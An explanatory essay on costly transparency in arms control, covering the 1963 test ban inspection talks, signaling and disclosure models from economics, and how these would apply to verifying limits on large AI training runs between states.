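# Costly transparency: how compliant states try to prove they are not cheating

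## What it takes to prove that nothing is being hidden

Costly transparency is a way for a compliant state to convince others that it is not cheating on an arms agreement. The state voluntarily opens its sites, records or people to inspection and accepts the resulting loss of money, secrets or security. It hopes that a state with something to hide would lose too much by doing the same. Most experience with costly transparency comes from nuclear weapons, and the difficulty of proving that nothing is hidden was already plain in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963.

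In those talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to end all nuclear testing. Moscow would allow at most three foreign inspections a year on its territory, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs, which record tremors in the earth, could detect a large underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. Inspectors travelling to a site could also see whatever lay along the way. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often maintained that more than three visits a year amounted to spying.

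The haggling had gone on for about three years by then, and Washington did most of the moving. President John F. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, put the American demand at eight to ten visits in a message dated December 28, 1962, and regretted that Moscow had not moved to match. Here are the bids over the whole period, as that letter, the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* and Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* report them:

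| Date | Washington's demand (visits a year) | Moscow's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | three |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20, rising with the number of unexplained tremors | three |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | eight to ten | two or three |
| February 1963 | seven | two or three |

A misunderstanding caused part of the final gap between the two sides. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side concluded that Washington would settle for two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. So when Khrushchev offered two or three, he thought he was accepting an American proposal.

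The United States and Britain held that the number of visits must follow from scientific fact and from what the instruments could detect, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay that applies the history of arms control to AI, argues that the American figure of seven and the Soviet figure of three were political judgments about how much doubt each government could tolerate. The evidence mostly supports him, although better seismic data did help Washington lower its figure. Neither leader ever proposed five, the obvious midpoint, and the National Academies attribute this to domestic politics. Kennedy feared the reaction of the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues in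 getting them to accept three.

As a rough illustration, suppose that seismographs record 70 unexplained tremors in a year and that one of them was a bomb. Inspectors who pick sites at random will find it about 4 percent of the time with three visits and 10 percent of the time with seven. Real inspectors would choose better, since, as Kennedy pointed out, a tremor from a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious. Even a modest chance of exposure might also deter a government. Still, seven visits would have left Washington with considerable doubt, and no quota of inspections would help with a blast that the instruments missed altogether. American studies had found that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more. The Soviet delegation dismissed this as an attempt to prevent agreement.

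On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections. When the American envoy Averell Harriman reached Moscow two weeks later, Khrushchev told him he would accept none. Harriman repeated Kennedy's assurance that the United States had no intention of using inspections to spy. According to Harriman's report to Washington, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev replied that this reminded him of a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

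The treaty that the three governments signed that August bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could monitor the other with its own instruments. It does not ban underground tests, which continued for three more decades. Besides the quota of visits, the sides disagreed over the number of automatic seismic stations (three against eight to ten) and how inspections would be carried out. The National Academies doubt that a compromise on the quota alone would have produced a working system.

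### Why a clean visit does not settle the matter

A government can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by setting one off. Proving that it has none takes much longer, because each visit can rule out only one place on one day, and the observer can always think of another place. Some of these places will be far-fetched. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, recalled to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, that American military officers had argued that the Soviets might test behind the moon.

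A compliant state is one that now keeps the limit, whatever it did in the past. South Africa built nuclear weapons but dismantled them before inviting inspectors in, so it counts as compliant from then on. A violator is a state that is secretly breaking the limit. The observer is the state or body that has to decide whether to believe a claim of compliance. A state can be both an observer and a suspect, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1963, when each was judging the other's nuclear testing.

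How much a clean inspection reassures an observer depends heavily on prior suspicion, which is how likely the observer thought a violation was before the new evidence. Suppose a compliant state always passes a visit and a violator, by hiding things well, passes half the time. After a clean result, an observer who thought there was a 10 percent chance of cheating will drop to about 5 percent, while one who started at 90 percent will drop only to about 82 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the second still thinks the state is probably cheating.

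Protesting its innocence does not help a compliant state either, because a violator will say the same thing. Cheap talk is a claim that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check, and a claim must meet both conditions to count. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that a bare pledge to stop testing would be enough, because other countries would record any explosion and expose the guilty government. He was close enough to right about atmospheric tests that the 1963 treaty contains no inspections. Instruments were not good enough for underground tests, so the same pledge was cheap talk there. Harriman's assurance about spying was also cheap talk, at least to Khrushchev, who did not believe that an escort could keep watch all the time.

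A signal is an observable act that reveals something about the state performing it because the other kind of state would not or could not copy it. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) illustrates this with car warranties in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. A buyer cannot judge an engine, and every manufacturer says that its cars are good. The maker of a good car can afford to promise ten years of free repairs because it expects to make few of them. The maker of a bad car would be paying constantly, so it offers two years. The buyer can therefore judge the engine by the length of the warranty. Slantchev is writing about how a state shows that it is willing to fight, but a state that wants to show its innocence also needs an act that would be a greater burden for a cheat than for an innocent state.

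### Inspection by right and inspection by invitation

In nuclear matters the observer is often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its main task is to check, through regular inspections and bookkeeping known as safeguards, that states' nuclear material stays out of weapons. Robert Kelley, who took part in the agency's weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the longest phase of any disarmament is checking whether a state's declaration is correct and complete.

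Under a modern safeguards agreement, a state first submits an initial report listing all its nuclear material. The report is correct if what it lists is true, such as the number of kilograms of uranium in a particular building. It is complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can finish checking correctness if they have the list, some scales and enough time. Completeness is harder to prove, because inspectors may find no undeclared material even when some exists. Four countries (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) still have agreements of an older type, under which the state places only part of its material and facilities under inspection and does not have to make a full declaration.

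The agency has the formal right to go beyond routine checks and call a special inspection. Kelley thinks it has in practice forfeited this right by not using it for some fifty years, with two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding a special inspection touches on a state's sovereignty and can start a crisis. Many states have since signed an additional protocol, based on a model text of 1997, that gives the agency wider powers to ask questions and visit suspicious facilities. For awkward questions, the agency tends to rely on the transparency visit, an inspection that a state invites without being obliged to. It is informal, usually cooperative, and quiet enough that neither side loses face.

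Inviting inspectors voluntarily may tell an observer more than admitting them as a treaty requires, because even a careful violator will admit treaty inspectors rather than give itself away by refusing. How much more depends on how free the state was not to invite them. Kelley writes that each side can *claim* a transparency visit is voluntary, and some such visits surely follow a private warning about what will happen otherwise. An invitation made after such a warning is weaker evidence than an unprompted one.

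### What openness can cost

The most obvious burden is money and staff time. In 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to design a control system for a test ban and proposed a network of 160 to 180 staffed land posts (accounts differ) and ten ships. Even a modest visit requires escorts, translators and engineers who remember where things were. This is probably the easiest burden for a state rich enough to build the weapons, and a violator can usually bear it too.

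The harm from exposed secrets is harder to measure. Secrecy cost is what a state loses when an inspection reveals legitimate secrets unrelated to any violation, such as a lawful weapon design or a company's manufacturing process. In his letter to Khrushchev, Kennedy acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might come from the site of a highly sensitive defense installation. He called this "a real problem" for which the two governments would have to find some arrangement. He was also willing to accept security measures on the inspectors' journey if they could confirm that they had reached the right place.

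Military vulnerability is a separate harm from the loss of a secret, though the same disclosure often causes both. An adversary that has confirmed a base's location can hit it, and one that has learned how thin the defenses are can press harder in a crisis. The harm may not come for years, or ever, so the government asking for access can easily underrate it and the government granting access can easily exaggerate it. Khrushchev said that the American plan for controls would subject Soviet defense to "the will of a third party". It is hard to tell from outside how much of that was real military fear and how much was bargaining.

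The last kind of sacrifice is giving up an option for good, unlike restraint that a government can reverse. The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 with little more than public statements to hold them to it. On August 30, 1961, Moscow announced that it would start again. It did so within about two days and carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days. Nearly three years without testing had barely reduced its ability to test. Kazakhstan, by contrast, could not take back its decision in 1994 to let the United States remove roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. Washington wanted the uranium out because the storage was insecure, and nobody was asking Kazakhstan to prove its innocence, but the removal is still an example of an irreversible step.

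### The terms that AI adds

Daley asks how these lessons would apply to an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI, in which each side would have to declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Chips, here meaning the specialized processors that AI developers use by the thousand, perform these operations. A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips, along with the power supply, cooling and network cables they need to work together.

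Large data centers are easier to find than a bomb hidden underground because they use a great deal of electricity and land, but it is harder to determine what they are being used for. The same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To establish that a particular run stayed under the limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, and what they were computing.

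A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by a training run. They fit in a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Inspectors therefore have limited time to find a forbidden run. Daley notes that a monitoring system that detects one only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning.

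## How paying for openness sets the innocent apart

To be believed, a compliant state has to do something that a violator would not copy, and talk rarely qualifies. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, call an arms treaty that nobody can enforce pure cheap talk, although they find that such talk can still be useful. In their model of an arms race, each government privately knows how badly it wants weapons and sends a friendly or a hostile message before deciding whether to build. Fairly tough governments send the hostile message because they most want to know what the other side will do. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send the friendly message, because both mainly want the other side to stay unarmed.

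So talk can head off some arms races, but a friendly message still doesn't let an observer tell a peaceful government from the worst kind. Baliga and Sjöström's example of the worst kind is Germany in 1935, when it signed a naval accord that limited its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The British knew that Hitler's military strength was hard to assess, but they thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to respect.

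### Job applicants and diplomas

The standard account of acts that do separate the types comes from the labor market. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this model teaches them nothing useful for the job and matters only because strong workers find it easier. A level y of education costs a weak worker y, in money and effort, and a strong worker half as much.

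Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain level of education, y\*, is strong. The employer pays those applicants 2 and everyone else 1. Applicants gain nothing from studying beyond y\* or from stopping short of it, so each gets either exactly y\* or no education.

- A weak worker who gets the diploma ends up with 2 − y\*. Without it she has 1, so she stays away if y\* is more than 1.
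- A strong worker who gets the diploma ends up with 2 − y\*/2. That beats 1 as long as y\* is less than 2.

For any y\* between 1 and 2, strong workers get the diploma, weak workers do not, and the employer's belief is correct. At y\* = 1.5, a strong worker with the diploma nets 1.25, while a weak one would net only 0.5. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types act differently and so reveal their type.

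A signal works only if it costs the wrong type more than the right type. If education cost everyone the same, Spence points out, all applicants would respond to the wage offer in the same way, and the employer could learn nothing from their choices. The result would be a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which both types act alike. In one of Spence's examples, the employer assumes that anyone without a diploma is weak, so every applicant gets one and the diploma is no evidence of ability. Inspections could become uninformative in the same way. If refusing a visit makes a state look guilty, and the visit has no chance of finding anything, every state will keep admitting inspectors and observers will learn nothing from their doing so.

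Meeting the condition on costs does not guarantee separation. Suppose workers can get only one or three units of education. One unit costs too little to deter weak workers, and three units cost a strong worker 1.5 for a gain of 1, so neither amount separates strong workers from weak ones.

Even when the diploma sorts workers correctly, it may cost more than necessary. Raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 does not improve the sorting, and it cuts what a strong worker keeps after the cost of the diploma from 1.45 to 1.05. Everyone can end up worse off than if diplomas did not exist. If half the applicants are strong and nobody can signal, the employer pays everybody the average, 1.5. With diplomas, weak workers get 1 and strong workers keep less than 1.5, yet a strong worker who skipped the diploma alone would be paid as a weak one. By the same logic, states with a good reputation may prefer a world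 in which nobody expects transparency visits.

Spence also considers traits that an applicant cannot change, such as sex or a criminal record. He calls these indices, a term he took from a book by Robert Jervis on international relations. Since an employer can compare men with men and women with women, two groups with identical abilities may face different standards, say 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. Both standards can last because each produces results that confirm the employer's beliefs. A state's history of violations is also an index, so of two equally compliant states, the one with the bad record may have to reveal much more to earn the same trust.

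### From diplomas to inspections

Now put a state in the applicant's place and an observer in the employer's. The state can open its sites or refuse. Its choice depends on the following quantities, all in the same units of national loss:

- **c** is the secrecy cost of opening.
- **p** is the chance that the inspection catches a violator.
- **L** is everything a caught violator loses, including the hidden program itself, its remaining credibility, and whatever punishment follows.
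- **R** is the penalty for refusing, such as sanctions, lost aid or a greater risk of attack.

A compliant state that opens pays c. If it refuses, it pays R. It will therefore open when c ≤ R.

A violator that opens also pays c, because inspectors see its legitimate secrets too. On top of that it runs a risk p of losing L, which costs it pL on average. Its expected cost of opening is c + pL, so it will refuse when R ≤ c + pL. (At exact equality the state does not care either way, and the model assumes that it picks the option that keeps the types apart.)

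Only compliant states open when both conditions hold:

c ≤ R ≤ c + pL

Take c = 2, p = 0.5 and L = 10. Opening costs a compliant state 2 and costs a violator 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 on average. Here is what happens at various penalties for refusing:

| Penalty for refusing (R) | Compliant states | Violators | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | refuse | nothing |
| 5 | open | refuse | which states are violators |
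| 9 | open | open | only what inspectors find |

Suppose there are 100 states and 20 of them are violators. At R = 5, the 80 compliant states open and the 20 violators refuse, so the observer knows that every state that opened is compliant. At R = 1, nobody opens, and the observer still thinks that any given state has a 20 percent chance of cheating. At R = 9, all 100 open. Inspectors catch 10 violators, but the other 10 pass along with the 80 compliant states, so a state with a clean result still has about an 11 percent chance of being guilty (10 in 90).

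Paradoxically, then, raising the penalty from 5 to 9 makes the observer trust a clean result less. The harsher penalty does give inspectors physical evidence against 10 violators. At R = 5 the observer can only infer cheating from 20 refusals, which might not persuade other governments to act. The 20 violators also accept the penalty and keep their weapons programs, so separating them from compliant states does not stop them from cheating.

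The model treats R as given, but in practice observers decide how harshly to punish a refusal. Once a refusal at R = 5 has revealed a violator, the observer has good reason to punish that state as if inspectors had caught it, which would raise R to 10. Violators who expect this will prefer to open and risk being caught, since their average loss from doing so is only 7. To keep violators from opening alongside innocent states, observers must either limit the punishment for refusal or have better inspectors. With c = 2 and L = 10, a violator will refuse even at R = 10 if p is above 0.8, because opening would then mean giving up its secrets and very probably losing L as well.

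Holding back is also fairer if some of the states that refuse are innocent but have very valuable secrets. In the model so far, all states have the same c. If c differs between states, a refusal no longer proves guilt.

Spence's problem with lumps carries over. Suppose a government can offer either a guided tour, with c = 0.5 and p = 0.05, or full access to a military base, with c = 8 and p = 0.9. With R = 5 and L = 10, the tour costs a violator only 1 on average, so everyone offers it. Full access costs even a compliant state 8, so nobody offers it. An intermediate visit like the one in the table would separate the types, but someone has to design it first. When the uninformed side designs the choice, game theorists call it screening. Slantchev illustrates this with King Solomon, who found out which of two women was a baby's mother by ordering the baby cut in half. The real mother begged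 him to give the child to the other woman, who had accepted the order. Slantchev thinks the false mother was a fool, since she could have said the same thing, so a designer of inspections should assume that violators are cleverer than she was.

### The expense does not separate anyone

The types separate when the penalty R lies between c and c + pL, a range whose width, pL, does not depend on the secrecy cost c. Raising c from 2 to 4 moves the range from 2–7 to 4–9. At R = 5 the types still separate, but the secrecy cost to compliant states doubles. Raising c to 6 would make compliant states refuse too. With c at 2, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 widens the range to 2–11, so even R = 9 separates the types.

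If p is zero, the range shrinks to the single point R = c, where compliant states and violators face exactly the same choice. A visit can therefore do a state great harm and still prove nothing about its compliance. Suppose a government suspected of enriching uranium lets foreign officers photograph its newest fighter jets. It gives up a real secret, but a state that was enriching uranium could have given up the same secret with the same loss, and the photographs wouldn't show whether it was enriching. The term "costly transparency" is a bit misleading, because only costs that fall solely on violators count as evidence, while the costs that fall on every state just need to be low enough for compliant states to accept.

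False alarms, unlike better detection, narrow the range. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability f, opening costs it c + fL, and the width of the range falls to (p − f)L. With f = 0.1 in the example, the range narrows from 2–7 to 3–7. If inspectors accuse compliant states as often as cheaters, the range disappears, and openness cannot distinguish the two however severe the punishment.

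A violator decides whether to open based on its own estimate of p, the chance that inspectors would catch it. A violator that is too confident in its hiding places will invite inspectors in, and good inspectors will catch it. An observer that overrates its inspectors makes a more dangerous mistake, because it may believe that violators would never dare to open and so take every invitation as proof of innocence.

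### Burning money

Economists call it "burning money" when a sender signals purely by visibly destroying something of value. This costs every type the same, so it fails Spence's condition. It can separate the types only if they gain different amounts from being believed.

Burning money is a poor way to prove innocence in arms control. Suppose a compliant state gains 5 from being trusted, because sanctions end. A violator gains the same 5, plus perhaps 3 more because it can finish its weapon undisturbed. Both states would be willing to burn up to 5, but only the violator would burn between 5 and 8. An observer who took burning a large sum as a sign of innocence would therefore trust violators instead of compliant states.

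A compliant state could also gain more from being trusted than a violator does, because it expects the trust to last longer. Suppose trust is worth 1 a year, and the compliant state expects to keep it for ten years while the violator expects to be exposed after three. The compliant state then gains 10 and the violator gains 3, so only the compliant state would give up 4 to win that trust. But this works only because the violator expects exposure, so it depends on detection just as inspections do, though the detection comes later.

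Slantchev's notes contain a crisis game in which mobilizing forces costs 5 for a tough state, which would rather fight than back down, and 11 for a weak state. Winning is worth 10 to either. A weak state therefore never mobilizes, since even victory would leave it at −1, and anyone who sees a mobilization knows that the state is tough. If the weak state's cost is only 7, a successful bluff yields 3 and it will sometimes try one. In the region where bluffing occurs, the opponent still resists only 15 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when mobilizing is free, and the risk of war is less than a third as high. So a signal may be useful even if some cheats copy it and it is not conclusive.

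Slantchev calls the cost of mobilizing sunk, because the state bears it whatever happens next. He contrasts it with tying one's hands, where a leader makes a public promise and is penalized only for breaking it. Opening a site combines the two. The secrecy cost c is sunk, while L works like the penalty for a broken promise, because only violators face it. Ideally, c would be close to zero and pL very large, so the innocent could prove themselves while giving up almost nothing. In Slantchev's game, though, tying hands makes weak and tough states behave alike, because even the weak state is committed to fight. Permanent inspectors might similarly lead a would-be violator to give up cheating. The observer would then be unable to tell which states had been tempted, but that would matter little if all of them complied.

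### When proof is free

Two papers from 1981 examine what happens if c is zero and anyone can check the proof. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The buyer knows that the seller knows how many are in it, and the seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller knows that the buyer will always assume the lowest number consistent with the statement, and so might as well give the exact number.

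Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If reporting is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavorable data. The salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

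The argument also works step by step among states. Suppose four states have 0, 10, 20 and 30 kilograms of undeclared plutonium, and each can prove its figure for free. The state with none shows its empty stores. An observer then assumes that the silent states have 20 kilograms on average, so the state with 10 gains by coming forward. That raises the average for the remaining two to 25, so the state with 20 comes forward, and the observer can infer that the last state has 30. When the question is only whether a state is cheating, one step is enough, because every innocent state discloses and observers can conclude that the silent ones are guilty.

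If proof is free and perfect, then c = 0 and p = 1 in the earlier condition, so the types separate at any penalty from 0 up to L, and observers do not have to calibrate anything. This may be why people find it so natural to say that a state with nothing to hide should have no objection to inspection. But the saying depends on these assumptions, and arms control regularly violates them.

Proof is rarely free, because inspection exposes lawful secrets. Milgrom's argument also requires that the buyer can detect missing data. Arms inspectors often cannot, which is again the problem of completeness. A violator can open every site on its list and describe each one truthfully, but leave the important one off. Unless the observer has some independent way of knowing that a site is missing, it has no specific omission to be skeptical about.

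The argument also assumes that the observer knows what the other side knows. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that full disclosure no longer occurs if there is doubt about this. A government with sloppy records may be unable to explain what happened to a shipment fifteen years ago, and from outside it looks like a government that knows the answer and is hiding it. Once observers allow for honest ignorance, they can no longer treat silence as proof of guilt, and guilty governments can claim to be disorganized.

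When nobody can check quality directly, Grossman turns to warranties, like those in Slantchev's car example. Inviting inspectors is rather like issuing a warranty, because the state accepts L if they find a violation. Grossman adds that buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. A state that invites inspectors but closes off certain buildings can likewise expect suspicion about those buildings, even if they contain nothing worse than a lawful missile design.

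### Repeated visits and short memories

Spence says his model concerns people who appear in the market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signaling, such as job applicants, who look for work a few times in a lifetime. States are few, last for generations, and deal with the same observers repeatedly, so some of his conclusions need adjusting for them.

Repeated inspections make detection more likely. In the example with R = 9, where all 100 states opened, 10 violators slipped through the first round. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of slipping through each later visit, a second clean visit lowers the chance of guilt from 11 percent to about 6 percent, and a third lowers it to 3 percent. Asking for two visits at the outset could restore separation. A violator would face a 75 percent chance of detection, and if the second visit exposed no new secrets,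 opening would cost it 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 on average, so at R = 9 it would refuse. These results require each visit to have a new chance of finding the violation. If inspectors go back to the same buildings and the violation is somewhere else, the chance of guilt stays at 11 percent however often they return.

Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, models a long relationship in which one side may be deceiving and the other can check each period, at a cost. Everyone can see whether a check takes place, but only a check reveals the deceiver's conduct. In equilibrium, the checking side inspects whenever its belief in the other's honesty falls below a threshold, and it inspects less as clean results accumulate. More checking is needed when the temptation to cheat is greater, and less when the parties care more about the future, because a deceiver who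 gets caught then has more to lose. In the terms used here, a long future raises L. A government that expects to fall within the year has a much smaller L, so its openness is weaker evidence.

Lukyanov also finds that a limited, publicly visible punishment can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship. That is encouraging for arms control, since states can rarely break off relations for good. His results are less directly useful on whether an innocent state should volunteer for checks, because the side under suspicion in his model cannot refuse them. But each clean check in the model improves a reputation for honesty, which doesn't improve in periods without checks, so a state that invites visits early may face fewer later.

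This assumes that observers remember. Governments change, and a visit that convinced one administration may mean little to the next. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study an extreme version in which two groups meet over many generations, and each generation keeps only one memory of the other side's behavior, which may be wrong. Before each meeting, the older party can send a private message of reassurance at a cost to itself. A group that always chooses conflict can send it at the same cost, so this is a form of burning money. If the cost is too low, hostile groups copy the message and it no longer reassures. If the cost is too high, nobody sends it. In between, peaceful groups sometimes send it, but only when they remember the last encounter as hostile. The message lowers the risk that a conflict starts between two peaceful groups, but it does not shorten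 a conflict already under way, and the next generation has to pay again.

In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, even a small chance that a message leaks and creates a public record changes the outcome. A leaked success can lead every later generation to cooperate, and a leaked failure can lock them into permanent distrust. They conclude that public pledges are better when audiences can agree to forgive after a single success, and that private channels are safer otherwise. The quietness of the transparency visit therefore has a drawback. If the visit goes well, few people will know about it, and the state may have to prove its innocence again to observers who never heard of it.

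## Why innocent states also refuse to open up

In "Cooperation, Signals, and Sanctions" (*Nonproliferation Review*, vol. 16, no. 3, 2009), Scott Helfstein uses a game-theoretic model to test the common assumption that innocent states welcome inspectors and only guilty ones obstruct them. States in the model choose how far to cooperate with inspectors, and they lose some secrecy whenever an inspection is effective. He finds that states building nuclear weapons behave differently from the others only when the likelihood of proliferation is high and the punishment is moderate.

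Under the earlier condition, c ≤ R ≤ c + pL, the penalty for refusing (R) must be moderate. If it is below c, every state stays closed, and if it is above c + pL, violators open up too.

One likely reason suspicion has to be high is that sanctions also hurt the observer, so it will not impose them when the chance of guilt is too low. Suppose the observer loses 1 by punishing a refusal and gains 4 if the state is a violator. The observer then gains from punishing only if the chance of guilt is above 25 percent. If 20 of 100 states are violators and all 100 refuse, each has a 20 percent chance of being guilty and the observer does nothing. R is then zero, and no innocent state has a reason to accept the loss of 2 from opening. If 30 of the 100 are violators, the observer will punish refusals even when every state refuses, so innocent states start to open.

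Separation is slightly easier to sustain in this simple version than in Helfstein's result. With 20 violators, it can last once it exists, because only violators refuse to open up and the observer is sure enough of their guilt to punish them. But if all the states start out closed, none has a reason to open up first.

### Innocent states with expensive secrets

In the example of 100 states, every state had the same secrecy cost of 2. Now suppose 20 of the 80 innocent states have much more valuable secrets, so opening costs them 6. Violators still have an expected cost of 7.

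| Group | Number | Expected cost of opening | R = 5 | R = 6.5 | R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, secrecy cost 2 | 60 | 2 | open | open | open |
| Innocent, secrecy cost 6 | 20 | 6 | refuse | open | open |
| Violators | 20 | 7 | refuse | refuse | open |

At R = 5, 40 states stay closed and half of them are innocent, so an observer who treats them all alike will either punish 20 innocent states or let 20 violators off. Refusing also raises each innocent state's apparent chance of guilt from 20 to 50 percent.

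A penalty between 6 and 7 would still sort everyone correctly, but the observer would have to know these figures precisely to set one in so narrow a range. If the more valuable secrets were worth 8, no penalty would work, because any R high enough to make those innocent states open up would also make the violators open up. In general, sorting fails when some innocent state's secrets are worth over pL more than a violator's. Asking governments how valuable their secrets are does not help, because a violator can exaggerate too.

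A fair observer can discourage innocent states from opening up. Suppose it punishes in proportion to its suspicion, with a penalty of 5 for a state it is sure is cheating. In the example above, closed states have a 50 percent chance of being guilty and face a penalty of 2.5, so the 60 innocent states with less sensitive secrets still open up. Now suppose 60 innocent states have highly sensitive secrets and only 20 have less sensitive ones. If those 20 open up, 80 states remain closed, a quarter of them guilty, and the penalty falls to 1.25. That is less than the harm the 20 states would suffer by revealing their secrets, so they stay closed too. The observer is left with its original estimate that each state has a 20 percent chance of cheating.

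Grossman and Milgrom's argument that a seller's silence reveals bad news depends on proof being free. In the early 1980s, the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia separately showed that when disclosure is costly, only those with good enough news disclose it. The rest keep quiet, so the audience can no longer take silence as a sign of the worst possible news.

Suppose the same four states have 0, 10, 20 and 30 kilograms of undeclared plutonium. Each loses 1 to sanctions for every 10 kilograms an observer believes it has, and 1.2 in exposed secrets if it proves its true figure. If all four stay silent, the observer assumes each has the average of 15 kilograms, and each loses 1.5. The state with none therefore does better to prove it and lose 1.2. The observer then assumes the other three have their average of 20 kilograms, and each loses 2. The state with 10 kilograms would lose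 2.2 by proving its figure (1 to sanctions and 1.2 in exposed secrets), so it stays silent and lets the observer overestimate. If proof meant losing 1.6 in exposed secrets, even the state with no plutonium would stay silent.

### When the observer could use what it learns

The discussion so far treats the secrecy cost as fixed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace it to what an adversary could do with the information. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, even though rivals could in principle agree on the outcome their arms would have produced and save the money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can allow inspections.

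In their model, a monitoring state and a state that might arm bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. The monitoring state can make an offer or take a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. The monitoring state may miss a violation but never sees one that isn't there.

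Sometimes satellites and spies are good enough that no inspections are needed. Such a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- **k** is what one period of secret arming costs.
- **λ** is the chance that this effort produces the weapon.
- **τ** is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- **W** is what the future is worth to the arming state once it has the weapon, and **V** is what it is worth if the deal collapses.
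- **S** is what the two sides together save by having a deal, since they avoid the expense of arming and conflict.
- **δ** is how much next period counts compared with this one.

The left side is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light and ends the reward. Cheating comes to light either when the weapon appears (λ) or when the monitoring state notices the attempt first. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

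As an invented example, suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 to the two sides over the whole future, with δ = 0.9, S = 2, k = 0.1, λ = 0.2, W = 8 and V = 3. The temptation is then 0.8, and the deal holds if τ is at least 31 percent. If λ, the chance of quickly getting the weapon, rises from 20 to 30 percent, τ has to be at least 56 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is lower for a limit of a hundred warheads than for a limit of zero, because one extra warhead matters much less under the higher limit.

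Suppose, in the same example, that satellites and spies would catch only 20 percent of attempts to cheat. Admitting inspectors would raise this to 50 percent, but the inspectors would also learn where the state's defenses are weak. The deal must then also meet a security requirement: the monitoring state must not learn enough to make it prefer attacking to keeping the deal.

Without inspections, attacking is worth 5 to the monitoring state. If inspections raise this to 5.5, attacking is worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 counted from the next period. The inspected state could also break the deal by expelling the inspectors and arming, which is worth 3.5 to it. These two values plus 1 for the current period come to 9.45. The whole dispute is worth 10, so there is enough to keep both states in the deal. If inspections instead raise the value of attacking to 7, the total is 10.8, and no division of 10 can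 satisfy both.

A compromise on access may satisfy neither government. Suppose they settle for lighter inspections that catch 25 percent of attempts and raise the value of attacking to 6.5. The monitoring state is still not reassured, because it needed inspections to catch at least 31 percent, and the inspected state is still not safe, because the total is 10.35.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, cheating would be caught at once and both sides would be no worse off than with no deal. In their model, then, agreements are blocked because the monitoring state cannot commit to not exploiting what it sees.

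In a model where two governments know everything about each other except whether the other is secretly arming, refusing to admit inspectors doesn't damage a state's reputation. In practice, observers don't know how dangerous an inspection would be to the state that refuses it, so they may mistake fear of attack for guilt.

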